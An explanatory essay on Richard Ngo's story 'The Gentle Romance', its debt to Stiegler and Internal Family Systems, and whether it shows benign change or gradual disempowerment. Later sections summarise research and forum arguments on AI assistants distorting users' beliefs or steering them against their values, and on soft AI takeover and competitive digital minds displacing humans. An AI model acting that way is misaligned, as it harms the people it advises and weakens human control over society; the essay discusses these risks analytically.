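# Richard Ngo's "The Gentle Romance": a story of gradual change from human to posthuman

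## What happens in "The Gentle Romance"?

Richard Ngo's *The Gentle Romance* is a science fiction short story released on 19 January 2025 by Asimov Press, an online publisher of essays and fiction. It follows a lonely, unnamed programmer from the week he switches on an AI assistant to a day some decades later when he is part of a collective mind and about to leave the solar system. In between, he marries, gives up his body and merges with his wife. No catastrophe interrupts these changes, and nobody forces them on him. Readers who follow AI safety have disagreed sharply about whether he gets a wonderful life or a slow and very comfortable death.

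Ngo told the physicist Steve Hsu in Manifold's *Dreamers and Doomers* (2026), a podcast interview, that he studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and machine learning at Cambridge, then worked as a research engineer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. After a year of a philosophy PhD, he joined OpenAI in 2021, where he was in effect the in-house futurist. He resigned in November 2024, two months before the story appeared. According to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* (2024), he told colleagues that the events of the previous year had made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world. He now works independently. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes his interest on its page *Richard Ngo* as "how subagents aggregate to form robust larger-scale agents", which is also roughly what happens to the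 story's hero.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its users or humanity want. *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022), another interview, describes the hard version of the problem as "aligning superhuman AI systems with human intentions". The story never uses the word "alignment". Its AI assistants are helpful and capable, but Ngo doesn't explain how anyone made them that way. A posthuman is a being that descends from a human mind but no longer has human limits or a human body. Uploading means moving a mind from a brain to a computer, and people disagree about whether the person survives it. In the story the move takes years, and Ngo calls its last step "full virtuality".

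### From the glasses to the brain scanner

At the start, the man has worn augmented reality glasses for months with the built-in assistant turned off, because the idea of an AI watching and judging him, as people do, makes him shudder. He gives in because each app on the glasses has its own AI, and none of them is much use outside its own app. The coding AI has no access to his email, and the one in his space colonization game loses track when he talks fast. The built-in assistant has all the data the glasses have collected, so it understands his commands. Within days he is telling it about his life, and talking to humans has begun to feel like hard work.

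He takes the next step after an embarrassing conversation. He meets a college friend he once had a crush on and has the assistant feed him witty lines, but she answers each one instantly. Her own assistant sends her flashes of abstract colour and shape instead of words. He asks whether such images might carry subliminal messages, but goes home and tries them anyway. A tutorial shows pictures and their translations alongside whatever he is doing until he can read the pictures alone. Half a dozen can convey a whole narrative, and after a month he seldom reads text. A pattern now hovers beside each friend to remind him of their last few conversations. He finds he can keep track of people's feelings, goes out for drinks with his team and joins a book club.

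At work the pictures let him see the structure of a whole codebase at a glance, but they leave him with more information than he has time to think about. So he finds a service that simulates his reasoning and returns what he would conclude after longer reflection. It first analyses the full history from his glasses. Then, whenever he solves a problem, it asks him what summary would have most helped an earlier version of himself, and once it has enough of his answers it predicts them. The early forecasts look a few minutes ahead, to where he will eat or what he will buy. Later ones cover how he will handle a difficult meeting or what he will wish he had spent the day on.

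He resents the voice at first, and hears arrogance in it. Some of the harshness is his own, since he is in the habit of calling himself an idiot. For a few days he records only calm, gentle messages; the predictions turn kinder, and he finds it easier to be kind to himself in turn. He names the voice his meta-self. Soon it attends meetings with other people's meta-selves on his behalf, warns him when he is being rude and settles quarrels with his friends before they start. (Several readers were already alarmed by this point.)

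He buys a brain scanner because something about the meta-self's phrasing still bothers him, a hint of "alien cognition underneath". The scanner reads thoughts by ultrasound, so the meta-self can extrapolate from his brain activity as well as from what he says and does. It also picks up thoughts at the edge of his awareness and gives his drives separate voices: one wants respect, another wants to be good, a third wants to be desired. He talks to each of them. Ngo is drawing on the work of Richard Schwartz, whom he credits at the end of the story and whose Internal Family Systems therapy treats a mind as a set of parts that a person can hear out and reconcile. The man finds more shame than he expected, some anger about how hard he must work for a compliment, and a childlike fear of making a mistake he cannot undo. As these conflicts ease, he begins to organize events for other people.

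At one of these, a writing evening for the book club, he meets Elena, the only character with a name, and she gives him her number. A few hours later, his meta-self prompts him to ask her out, and he does. The first date goes well. At home, he turns on the scanner to enjoy the feeling, but the meta-self points him to a sense of danger underneath it. He traces this to old humiliations, including a girl at school who called him a creep and a woman who never turned up at the restaurant. He decides that he is tougher now and calls Elena, who takes him dancing.

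### Copies, the implant and the hospital

Over the next few years, a portable headset replaces the desk machine. It tracks individual neurons and stores the data, gradually building a model of his entire brain. The meta-self used to be an AI's guess at what he would think, but he can now run copies of parts of his own mind on remote computers instead. AIs now program better than he does, so he spends his working day talking to users about their problems while the copies sift through everything else.

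Switching the copies on and off troubles him. They are only fragments, but he wonders whether they know what is happening to them and whether they are afraid. He would feel better if he could take their memories back into himself, but the headset can only read his brain. Writing to it requires a neural lace, a surgical brain implant. He thinks about it for weeks before having the operation. Safeguards make him check every edit two or three times. He now remembers what each copy lived through, and it feels like having two streams of consciousness, one of which carries on while his body sleeps. When he and Elena marry, he watches the ceremony from a thousand angles.

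Over the next decade the meta-self grows to fill hundreds of GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, and his biological brain is only one small component of it. Elena's meta-self grows too, and they begin sending thoughts directly to each other. This is hard because he is ashamed of how lost he was before he met her, and she fears he will leave her if he sees how much she dreads abandonment.

Most of his upgrades address a limitation that the previous one exposed. Faster reading left him too little time to think, and a machine that thought for him did not sound enough like him. Now his brain is the slow part. The rest of him can download skills and duplicate itself, so he shifts more and more of his thinking to it, until he feels more alive with his body asleep than awake. A few months later he and Elena choose full virtuality, in the passage that has divided readers most. Ngo describes the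 event in three sentences. The couple lie side by side in a hospital, holding hands, while their bodies "drift into a final sleep", and the man barely notices the change.

### One person, then many, then one again

Without bodies, the couple live much as before, but their minds can become more closely linked. After some months, they no longer want any separation. They hold a second wedding, during which they join their minds as closely as the two hemispheres of a brain. From that point on, Ngo writes "ze" and "zir" instead of "he" and "his".

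Ze spends subjective lifetimes in games and artworks that zir AIs make to order, and then decides to have children. To create them, ze runs zir mind backwards to the two infancies it came from, and picks three of the many ways those infant minds could combine. The children learn physics by launching rockets through simulated solar systems, and geometry by playing in four dimensions. They have practised self-acceptance since infancy, whereas their parent took years to learn it. They also constantly copy and rejoin themselves, grow up fast, and move on to environments too strange for zir to follow.

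With the children gone, ze looks up old friends, some of whom have joined a hivemind, in which many minds are connected so closely that they think as one, though each keeps some identity. Ze hesitates to join because the part of zir that always wanted to be exceptional sees this as giving in to conformity. Then ze realizes that wanting to be exceptional was a way of finding somewhere to belong, and joins. Billions of people outside keep their bodies, or upload and stay separate, although more of them join hiveminds over time.

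When humanity decides to settle other stars, a call goes out for volunteers to send copies of themselves. Zir hivemind debates whether it prefers exploration or peace, and for the first time cannot agree. It temporarily splits up so that each original member can choose, and the pronoun changes back to "he". He is alone in his own head for the first time in decades. The split also separates him from Elena, so he has to infer what she will decide. In Ngo's telling, at least, a merger can be undone and leave someone who believes he is the original man. He is astonished at how lonely it is, but has no doubt about his choice. He thinks of his younger self with love and looks forward to growing vaster and travelling farther, and the story ends in the middle of that sentence, on a dash.

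### The prediction and its fulfilment

That last paragraph responds to a conversation from the first pages. Soon after activating the assistant, the man argues with it about the future. He doubts that ending poverty would make lives worth living, since he has a good salary and healthcare but feels he is killing time until he dies. The assistant replies that a richer world will put more effort into curing loneliness, as well as cancer and ageing, and that people will be living in virtual worlds by the time they reach other solar systems. He bets that such posthumans would be disgusted by their primitive ancestors. "You'll look back and love your current self," it answers. He laughs and accuses it of making things up, and it tells him to wait and see.

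Everything the assistant forecasts for the man comes true in the order it predicted, ending with the story's closing "I love you." Ngo also prepares for this line in the middle of the story, when the meta-self begins as an imitation of the man's future self and he has to teach it to speak to him gently. At the end, an actual future self speaks to him gently without prompting. Whether that self can fairly judge the changes that produced it is contested.

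The epigraph, from Walt Whitman's 1850s poem "Crossing Brooklyn Ferry", sets up the same exchange across time. In the poem, Whitman watches the crowd on a ferry and then tells the people who will make the crossing "years hence" that they are more in his thoughts than they might suppose. Ngo's hero instead speaks to someone in the past, who cannot hear him and would not have believed him.

### How Ngo wrote it

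Ngo says he seldom plans a story; he starts writing and sees what happens. This time he knew roughly where the story would go, because he was working from Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction", an earlier story about a gradual passage out of ordinary human life. He wrote most of the text a little over a year before it was published and sent it to friends. One of them marked about 50 vague places with the comment "like what?" Ngo said this was extremely valuable but almost broke his will to finish. He spent about a year working through the comments. An editor at Asimov Press then revised the story, mostly to tone down overwrought passages. Ngo considers it an outlier in his fiction, which tends to be more abstract, and still thinks the opening is a little slow.

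Ngo later used the story's title for a book, *The Gentle Romance: Stories of AI and Humanity*, a collection of 22 stories that Encour Press published in December 2025. He announced it in *Book Announcement* the month before. Most of the stories are revised versions of work he had already put online, but three are new, including "Lentando", about a consultant whose copies struggle to hold the world together although they will soon be deleted. Ngo wrote that the stories are connected by the struggle to hold on to our identities through radical technological change. He told Hsu that the same question runs through his research, and that nobody yet knows, on a technical level, what an identity is.

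## How does it differ from "The Gentle Seduction", and what did Ngo mean by it?

Ngo added a credit after the story: "Inspired by The Gentle Seduction, Richard Schwartz, and Nick Cammarata." Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction" gave him his outline. Schwartz is the therapist whose work inspired the man's conversations with his inner voices. Cammarata is an AI researcher whose influence on the story is harder to identify.

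### Stiegler's story

Stiegler is an American novelist and software developer. He published "The Gentle Seduction" in the April 1989 issue of the science fiction magazine *Analog*, around the time he was managing Project Xanadu, an ambitious early hypertext system that never became a successful product. The heroine is 25 and works with trees and flowers near Mount Rainier. Jack, who is almost 33, works with computers, and she can't see why someone so clever is interested in her. He tells her about the singularity on a walk through the forest.

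Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularised the word "singularity". It means a point at which technology, above all the creation of minds greater than ours, changes the world so fast that nobody living before it can predict what comes after. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he calls it "a throwing away of all the previous rules" and thinks it might happen in an instant. His notes for a *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) also describe a slower version, a "soft takeoff" that takes years and whose beginning and end people may not agree on. Stiegler had already written about a transition like this in "The Gentle Seduction". Jack thinks the singularity is at least a century away, and the woman gets there by steps so small that none of them feels like the end of her old life.

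At first she wants neither immortality nor a computer in her head. She raises a family and grows old. Then a pill mends her back using nanotechnology, machines built on the scale of molecules. Other treatments make her young again, and eventually she takes the pill that installs a computer in her forehead. She glances through a phone book and finds that she no longer needs it. Leveau-Vallier (2016), in *The Gentle Seduction*, a short note on the story, observes that each device worries her until she tries it, and then "it just didn't seem to matter". She travels the solar system, and when humanity meets an alien mind, her steadiness helps people through the shock. She also learns that Jack, long gone, had kept reluctant people like her in mind when he worked on the technology, and she rebuilds him.

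The fan database Author Wars lists nominations for *The Gentle Seduction* in the *Analog* and *Locus* polls. Later readers disagreed about the story. In a MetaFilter thread named after one of Stiegler's sentences, *The constant undertone of the singing formed the theme that bound her* (2010), one person called it among the best stories they had ever read and another dismissed it as "nerd rapture". A reader called Nattie objected at length to Jack's habit of correcting the heroine about her own feelings, complaining that she accepts whatever he tells her and the plot then proves him right. Nattie did like the idea of changing gradually while still being yourself, which is the part Ngo kept.

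Readers were still having much the same argument in about January 2026, when the forum Hacker News discussed "The Gentle Seduction" again. In the copy of that discussion on frontpage, one reader calls the story "my vision for the future" and another calls it "technology propaganda". A third recognised the tale of the frog in slowly heating water and kept reading to see whether the plot would turn, but it didn't. One reader of Ngo's story similarly felt a growing dread while waiting for something to go wrong.

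### What Ngo changed

Stiegler's heroine likes her life, so the story has to show why someone who was doing fine without the technology would accept it. Ngo's protagonist has a commute and a home with bare walls, and he wanted to escape long before the AI arrived. As a teenager he dreamed of launching himself to another planet to get away from the monotony, and as an adult he plays a game about it. This arguably makes Ngo's case easier to make, since the man's evenings leave so much room for improvement.

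The stories also differ in what gets upgraded first. In Stiegler's, the woman takes a pill for her bad back, and she can easily tell whether it worked, using the same mind she had before she swallowed it. In Ngo's, the man's early upgrades change what he says to people, then how he reads, then how he makes decisions, so he is soon judging each new device with help from the last one. The benefits in Ngo's story are also harder to picture in advance. Most people can imagine wanting to be young again or to know every number in the phone book, but far fewer can imagine wanting to read the news as coloured shapes or to share a mind with their spouse. One reader who knew both stories thought Stiegler's had fewer disturbing elements, but found the two futures about equally good.

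The stories also differ in who does the seducing. The publisher's introduction to Stiegler's collection *The Gentle Seduction* (1990) calls technology the "gentle seducer" that leads people from Earth to mastery of the universe. But Jack is behind that technology, and the reader can see that he is motivated by care for the heroine. Ngo's story has no such character. The assistant tells the hero how he will feel one day, as Jack did for the heroine, but it is also the product, and it says of itself, "My mind is alien". The hero does argue with it, whereas Nattie could not get Stiegler's heroine to argue. He wonders about subliminal messages only once, then drops the subject. Ngo never says who built the assistant or what they hoped to gain from it.

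Stiegler's woman also remains one person, while Ngo's man gets happier each time a boundary comes down, whether inside his own head, between him and Elena, or between the couple and their friends. She learns to do many things at once, with a constant undertone of singing as "the theme that bound her mind together". Her firm sense of who she is makes her valuable when the alien appears, and Stiegler supposes that many people without it would not survive so much change. Whether anybody dies when the boundaries come down in Ngo's story is a separate dispute. Both characters look back with gratitude at the end, but she brings back the man who foresaw all this, while he sends his love to his younger self. The assistant, which was right about everything, is no longer in the story by then.

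An admirer of Stiegler's story once complained that he had made the problem easy for himself by writing about a relatively isolated person. Someone with few ties has fewer people to leave behind and nobody to beg her not to go. The complaint fits the opening of Ngo's story even better. The man appears to have no family, and his one old friend in the story is already ahead of him, reading in pictures. Ngo then gives him colleagues, a book club, a wife and children, but they all change in the same direction at about the same speed. Elena's meta-self grows "in synchrony" with his, and when the hivemind splits over whether to leave for the stars, he is certain she will choose as he does. Billions of people keep their bodies, but as far as the reader can tell he isn't close to any of them, so he never faces a test as hard as having a sister who refused the implant.

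### The voices in the scanner

The story clearly draws on the work of Schwartz, a family therapist whose clients in the 1980s began to describe "parts" of themselves that argued with one another. He tried treating the parts as he would treat a family. In his Internal Family Systems therapy, parts called exiles carry old pain, often from childhood. Protective parts try to hide this pain, either by preventing trouble (through planning, pleasing people or constant self-criticism) or by suppressing the pain once it surfaces, for instance with drink or rage. Schwartz also holds that everyone has a calm, curious and compassionate Self that no injury can destroy.

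In the therapy, the client mostly gets the Self to talk to the parts. The client notices a part, often through a feeling in the body, and asks what it fears would happen if it stopped doing its job. If the part comes to trust the Self, it may let the client approach the exile it has been guarding. The client doesn't try to get rid of any part, because each is trying to help, however badly.

The scanner scenes follow this closely. The man comes to see his drives as parts that hurt him "only because they don't understand how to work together". A graph in the corner of his vision shows which parts are active, and he learns to match them to sensations. He finds, for example, that shame about disappointing people is a tightness in his chest. Child-like parts surface later, as exiles do, and recoil when he pays attention to them. Ngo's one large change is that the patient no longer leads. The man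 admits he has never been good with children and doesn't know what to say, so the meta-self shows him how to approach them gently. The meta-self does the therapist's work, and because it is also a model of the man on a wiser day, it almost stands in for the Self.

The clinical evidence for the therapy is encouraging but limited. It comes mostly from small studies, some without a comparison group, and they can't show that parts exist as separate things in the brain. A person might feel better simply because they thought about their fears patiently and without contempt. In the story, a machine detects the parts directly, which confirms Schwartz's view, but research with real scanners hasn't settled the question. The plot could work without this detail. One of Ngo's readers, who had studied psychology for many years, thought an AI might not need much more emotional intelligence than a human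 to help people with their hang-ups, since unlimited patience and enthusiasm might be enough.

Cammarata's influence is the hardest on the list to identify. The credit gives only his name. He worked at OpenAI on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and is known online for writing about meditation and self-love. The kind messages the man records for his meta-self, or the closing "I love you", may reflect his influence, but that is a guess.

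### The same cure at three sizes

The man's inner quarrels end when the parts of his mind can hear each other. His marriage to Elena deepens once they let each other see their fears. After the two merge, their bond with their friends deepens once they stop fearing that the hivemind will make them ordinary. In each case, fear keeps minds, or parts of one mind, apart until they can communicate more fully. The fear then proves mistaken, and they can act together as something larger.

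Ngo marks the repetition with the image of tangled roots. The man's parts are like plants "whose roots have ensnared each other into a coercive mess", which need slow and careful untangling. Some years later his mind and Elena's "intertwine like the roots of two trees", and this time the tangle is a good thing because the two of them have learned to trust each other.

Ngo explores similar ideas in his 2025 essay *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency*, where he looks for a single theory of agents at every scale, from a drive inside a person to a whole organisation. He proposes treating an agent as a coalition of smaller agents, and asks which ways of making decisions would give the members good reason to be honest with one another. The story mostly skips this last question. Its minds are so open to each other that lying would be difficult, and the wishes behind a conflict turn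 out to be compatible whenever someone examines them. The exception is the hivemind's debate about the stars, where shared thought fails to reconcile the members and the coalition has to split.

### What the trees are doing

In an online discussion, a reader who had grown up in northern California objected to the line about the two trees, saying it made them wonder which of the couple "spiritually died" in the process. The reader argued that real forests are slow-moving systems of murder. Trees have no justice and no property rights in water, sunlight or nitrogen, and they die all the time because their neighbours choke them. In the forests of the reader's childhood, a fungus has been killing groups of oaks faster than new ones grow. It leaves bay trees alive, so in effect it helps them by killing their competitors.

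The reader added that most theories of trees cooperating underground depend on fungi connecting them or on the trees being clones. The reader suspected that people like these theories because they sound nice, and thought that boundaries between living things are normal and healthy. The reader couldn't tell whether Ngo favoured the future he had written, was luring his audience into errors of thought, or was just riffing, but thought each title suited the other story better. Stiegler's title would have made it clearer that algorithms were seducing Ngo's confused couple into killing themselves. Stiegler's heroine, by contrast, receives small improvements that anyone can understand, which turn out to be gifts from a man who loved her and got nothing for it.

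The reversal is neat, but it depends on a generous view of Jack. Nattie saw the same character as an overbearing man who told a woman what she felt. The other half, about Ngo, requires a seducer who wants something, and the story neither includes one nor rules one out.

Ngo told the reader that he is a romantic, in the sense that he believes symbiosis can bring arbitrarily large gains to those who are careful and skilful enough. He wrote that very few people are at present, and that part of what he wanted to convey was "what it looks like for AI to provide most of the requisite skill". In response to the objection, he said he thinks trees strangle each other because they aren't intelligent or capable enough to cooperate, not because that is the nature of symbiosis.

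So he meant the story sincerely, and did not intend the couple's happiness to trick the reader. It is less clear whether he is right about trees. Intelligence might resolve some of their conflicts. For example, two clever trees could ration water through a drought that would otherwise kill both. But light that lands on one leaf doesn't reach the leaf below it, and a clever tree that wanted all the light would be better at taking it. Skill helps those who already want to cooperate, but it can also help the stronger party avoid having to cooperate.

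In the story, most of the skill belongs to a third party. The man and Elena learn to open up with the help of AIs that understand them better than they understand themselves. They need that help most where their own judgement is weakest, which is also where they would find it hardest to notice bad advice. The fungus is likewise a third party to the oaks and the bays, and it benefits only the bays.

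Ngo's answer therefore depends on whose interests the AI serves. The story is somewhat reassuring, because the AI could have kept a lonely man talking to it every night, but he ends up with friends and a wife. Readers who doubt that it deserves his trust can reply that an AI can give good advice while serving someone else's interests. For example, the meta-self prompts him to ask Elena on a date, and he does, which is the best decision he ever makes, but a meta-self that earned a commission from restaurants would have given him the same advice.

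## Is this a benign transition or gradual disempowerment?

An assistant that served only its user could still harm him if he became unable to run his own life without it. Several people who discussed the story on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, thought it showed this happening. One found the early scenes dystopian and described the man as an AI's puppet, gradually losing the ability to think and talk for himself. This reader admitted that Ngo never depicts the loss, but considered it the inevitable result of asking an AI about every difficulty. Another compared the man to an addict who gets a brief moment of extra power from each upgrade and then needs a bigger one.

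"The Gentle Romance" reminded the first reader of Scott Alexander's "The Whispering Earring", a fable about a magical earring whose advice its wearers never regret taking. The earring starts with big decisions and, as it gets to know the wearer, moves on to breakfast and finally to single muscle movements. The wearers lead rich and admired lives, and when they die, the people preparing the bodies find that the thinking parts of the brains have wasted away.

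*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of The Whispering Earring* sums up the parable's standard moral, which it disputes, as "do not hand your agency to a benevolent-seeming optimizer". Alexander apparently intended a warning about becoming too powerful and conceded that the parable hadn't worked, as kazinator pointed out on Hacker News. The LessWrong reader who brought up the earring wasn't sure whether handing over agency is bad in itself or only because this particular earring might not be on the wearer's side.

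A third reader defended the story, arguing that the characters have a chance to reflect on what is good for them before each step, and that any pressure they feel to keep up with the neighbours is mild. No boss hints that the man will lose his job if he refuses an upgrade.

### Three chances to say no

The defence is stronger for some steps than for others. The man recites his assistant's quips to his college friend because he is nervous and wants to impress her. He can tell immediately that it is going badly, and he could easily go back to talking to her unaided. Instead he copies her better method. Nobody forces him to, but almost everyone he meets now consults an assistant, so without one he would be slower in conversation than they are.

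The protagonist seeks out a service that predicts him so that he can keep up at work. At first, he can check a forecast about where he will eat within the hour, but he hears it before he chooses the restaurant, so it may come true only because he followed it. Longer forecasts are even harder to test. The service tells him what he will wish he had spent the day on, he spends the day on it, and in the evening he is glad. To find out whether he would have reached the same view alone, he would have to leave some predictions unread, do the thinking himself and compare, which is the work he got the service to avoid. He could still turn it off, but by the time it is handling his meetings and friendships, he would have to relearn how to handle them himself.

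The protagonist thinks about the implant for weeks, and his motive is decent, since he is worried about what happens to his copies. The safeguards let him inspect each edit to his memory, but they can't easily help him judge all the edits together, because he judges with a mind that already contains the earlier ones. Removing the implant would presumably mean another operation and losing everything his copies had lived through. Ngo doesn't say whether anyone in this world has had one removed.

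So the man does reflect, most carefully on the step that is hardest to undo. The weak point is that he quickly adopts the predicted self, which then advises him on everything that follows.

The puppet reading is weaker because, before he gets the implant, the man has already stopped relying on an AI to guess his thoughts and begun running copies of parts of his own brain. An adviser copied from his own neurons is much less like an earring. But the copies arrive years after the predictions, and by then an AI has coached him on how to treat his friends, how to comfort his fears and when to ask Elena out. The headset therefore records a brain that the coaching has already shaped. A good therapist also shapes a patient's mind, and few people would call the patient a puppet. But a patient can ask other people about the therapist, while the man never tries to learn whether his coach was steering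 him towards goals of its own.

Some readers said what they would need before taking even the early steps. One would be halfway comfortable only if the software ran offline, under the user's full control, and sent nothing back to its maker, "and even then, probably not". Another was building private tools to record keystrokes and speech for use with a language model, and was training their metacognition in the hope of preserving their mind while relying on the tools more. This reader expected bad versions of the technology by default, but thought somebody has to work out the good ones, because people who refuse every version will be left behind either way.

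A stricter reader, who had consulted ChatGPT about the comment, held that anyone who lets ChatGPT inform a decision is no longer fully human with respect to that decision. Someone replied that search engines also use statistical methods to select what we see, and that people have long let books by dead strangers influence their decisions. The reply seems at least partly right, because if taking advice were enough to make people lose control of their decisions, nobody would ever have had control.

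### What users do with the assistants they have

One reader felt they were already at "the zeroeth stage of this story" because they relied so much on Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, as a second brain. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about people in that position, based on 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote it, so the company was studying its own product.

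The researchers count a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off in this sense, and neither is a programmer who can no longer read code but understands his codebase through pictures. Since the researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, more than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's.

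Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might badly distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million. But rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% for software development. AI help with friends and dates is likewise a greater risk to Ngo's protagonist than AI help with code.

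The closest match to the story is a group of users who had Claude write their romantic messages. In conversations of 50 to 100 or more exchanges, they asked what to say, and Claude gave them exact wording, emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before replying. Many sent the text with little or no change and came straight back for the next line. Some later told Claude they regretted a message, with phrases like "it wasn't me". About 270 conversations, or 0.018% of the whole sample, showed clear signs that someone had acted against their own values. This is probably an undercount, because it includes only people who said so in the same conversation.

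Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but fell well below it when users showed signs of having acted against their values. People can apparently like an interaction that misleads them, so the man's satisfaction with his meta-self is poor evidence that he remains in control. We can't learn much from the study about years of coaching, though, because it examined conversations one at a time and from only one company's users. It also couldn't detect the happier possibility in Ngo's story, that someone who begins by reciting lines eventually gets better at talking to people.

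The researchers expect teams of humans and AIs to outcompete unaided humans before AIs do so alone. They argue that if the humans in these teams act on values that aren't quite their own, a growing share of important work could drift away from what people want. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had already co-written the best-known paper on that larger drift.

### Societies that need people

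*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses a cup of coffee as an example. People in rich countries can reliably buy one because many strangers earn a living by growing, shipping and brewing coffee. The buyers have money because they, too, are paid to work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. So the economy serves people partly because it depends on their work and spending.

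States also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so even a dictator can't safely antagonize everyone. Cultures need people to hold and repeat their ideas, and a creed that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think these systems' dependence on people may matter more. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

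AI could end firms' and governments' dependence on people without any AI disobeying anyone. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states that live on oil. Fixing one problem can also create another. If the state pays everybody an income, people come to depend on its goodwill just as it stops depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over society as AI replaces them in many small steps. People might stay rich but decide less and less or, in the severe form, become unable to afford land, energy or food.

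To the people living through it, the milder form of disempowerment might look a lot like Ngo's story. Ngo wasn't responding to the paper, which came out days after the story. But Kulveit and colleagues wrote that "we lack a compelling positive vision" of capable AI integrated into society with people still in charge, and it is fair to ask how far the story provides one.

The story gives little detail about the economy. After AIs become better programmers than he is, the man keeps a job talking to users about their problems. One reader asked how, given that the AIs in the story are extremely good at understanding people. Another thought that someone greedy would connect the software that predicts the man's future self to other tools and hire it out, so that one person could do the work of a hundred and unemployment would rise fast. A later comment by Ngo could explain the man's job. In the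 interview on Hsu's podcast, he said that many jobs may already exist more because of law, politics or social ties than because of the value of the work, and that this sector might gradually take over the rest of the economy. The man may be paid for being human. If so, he depends on the continued generosity of whoever pays him, both for his salary and, a decade later, for the hundreds of GPUs that contain most of his mind.

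No government, law or election appears in the story, and nobody regulates the implant. "Humanity decides" to settle the stars and "a call goes out", but Ngo doesn't say who decided or who is calling. The reader who asked about the job also asked what legal framework keeps the AIs from taking over. After seeing a report that Ngo treats such ideas lightly and isn't attached to them as predictions, the reader concluded that the questions probably had no answers.

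The story covers culture in more detail, and its picture is close to the paper's. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that parts of culture may one day be accessible only through AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the courts. In the story, an AI composes the man's news, television and memories of his friends as pictures, including the rise and release of tension in each story. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, singles out for praise its argument that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, but will no longer have to once AI makes human labour obsolete. Ngo's hiveminds have kinder habits than the societies before them, but he doesn't say what keeps them kind.

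The story hardly mentions the AIs after they make games and artworks for the merged couple. One reader asked what had happened to them. Another thought such a peaceful world could be explained either by people having solved the alignment of both AI and human society, or by their having solved only AI alignment and there having been "a soft takeover that the humans don't even recognize".

### Would it matter if it were peaceful?

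In a forum reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, 2025), Matthew Barnett argued that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He noted that hardly anyone regrets the aristocracy's loss of influence in the industrial revolution. Barnett objects to AIs taking power by force, but not to people handing it over through law and trade. He expects so much wealth that people could live well on dividends, welfare, charity and a few jobs for which customers prefer a human.

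Duvenaud uses the same example as a warning. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he pointed out that the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. The two men agree about the history but differ over whose side to take. The comparison also makes our prospects look better than they are, because an aristocrat who lost an estate could still become a lawyer, while someone whose labour has no value has no such fallback.

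Ngo's characters give up power in the way Barnett approves of, one voluntary step at a time. Whether their consent makes this acceptable depends partly on the earlier question about the man, since consent is worth less when the party gaining influence also advises people on whether to consent.

Other replies to the paper disagree about how likely the process is. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* calls it the baseline outcome even if developers succeed in aligning AI with its users, and doubts that humans would survive it for long. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Ngo's story makes the same assumption, since every device the plot requires becomes available when it is needed.

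### The likelier versions

LessWrong's moderators curated the story, making it one of the few posts they recommend to the whole site. In their notice, they called it one of the best accounts of the good future that people should maybe expect if things go well. They also said that a worse future was much more likely, even if things went moderately well. In that future, the same events might take place but "subtly hollow out our humanity without us noticing".

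An essay posted on the forum in October 2025 describes one way this could happen. It starts from assumptions nearly as optimistic as those in Ngo's story, which it doesn't discuss. AI improves smoothly, and early superintelligence turns out to be somewhat nice. People learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems and build defences that stop any one AI from taking over the world, but they don't completely solve alignment or agree on a global halt.

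The trouble comes from competition. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, so some lineage will eventually try to grab as many resources as it can, and its descendants will inherit the habit. The others can be generous while the solar system has spare matter and energy. Once these run out, the minds that put the largest share of their resources into growth will end up with the most, and they may not be conscious. The writer tentatively guessed that within 10 to 80 years of such a takeoff, most biological humans would die, die out, or upload without quite having chosen to. A coalition of minds that still cared about things other than growth could prevent this, but it would have to act while it was still dominant. Because digital minds run so fast, a year's delay might give them the equivalent of hundreds or thousands of years to evolve.

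One commenter objected that AIs might turn out to be aligned even if nobody could prove it beforehand. Another doubted that anyone could plan so far ahead, and imagined a person in 1712 looking at an early steam engine and trying to arrange a good outcome for Twitter. This commenter preferred muddling through to any authority strong enough to stop evolution, because such an authority might be cruel.

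The argument still poses a problem for the story. Ngo's hiveminds multiply into the millions and can copy themselves at will, but they never compete for anything. The star colonists go out of curiosity and to fulfill an old dream, and no rival that wants the resources more gets there first. One of Ngo's readers doubted that merged humans would be competitive or flexible enough to last, and thought AI would more likely build its own civilization and leave humanity behind. To get as far as the hiveminds, people would have to slow or constrain AI considerably. If they do so in the story, Ngo doesn't show it.

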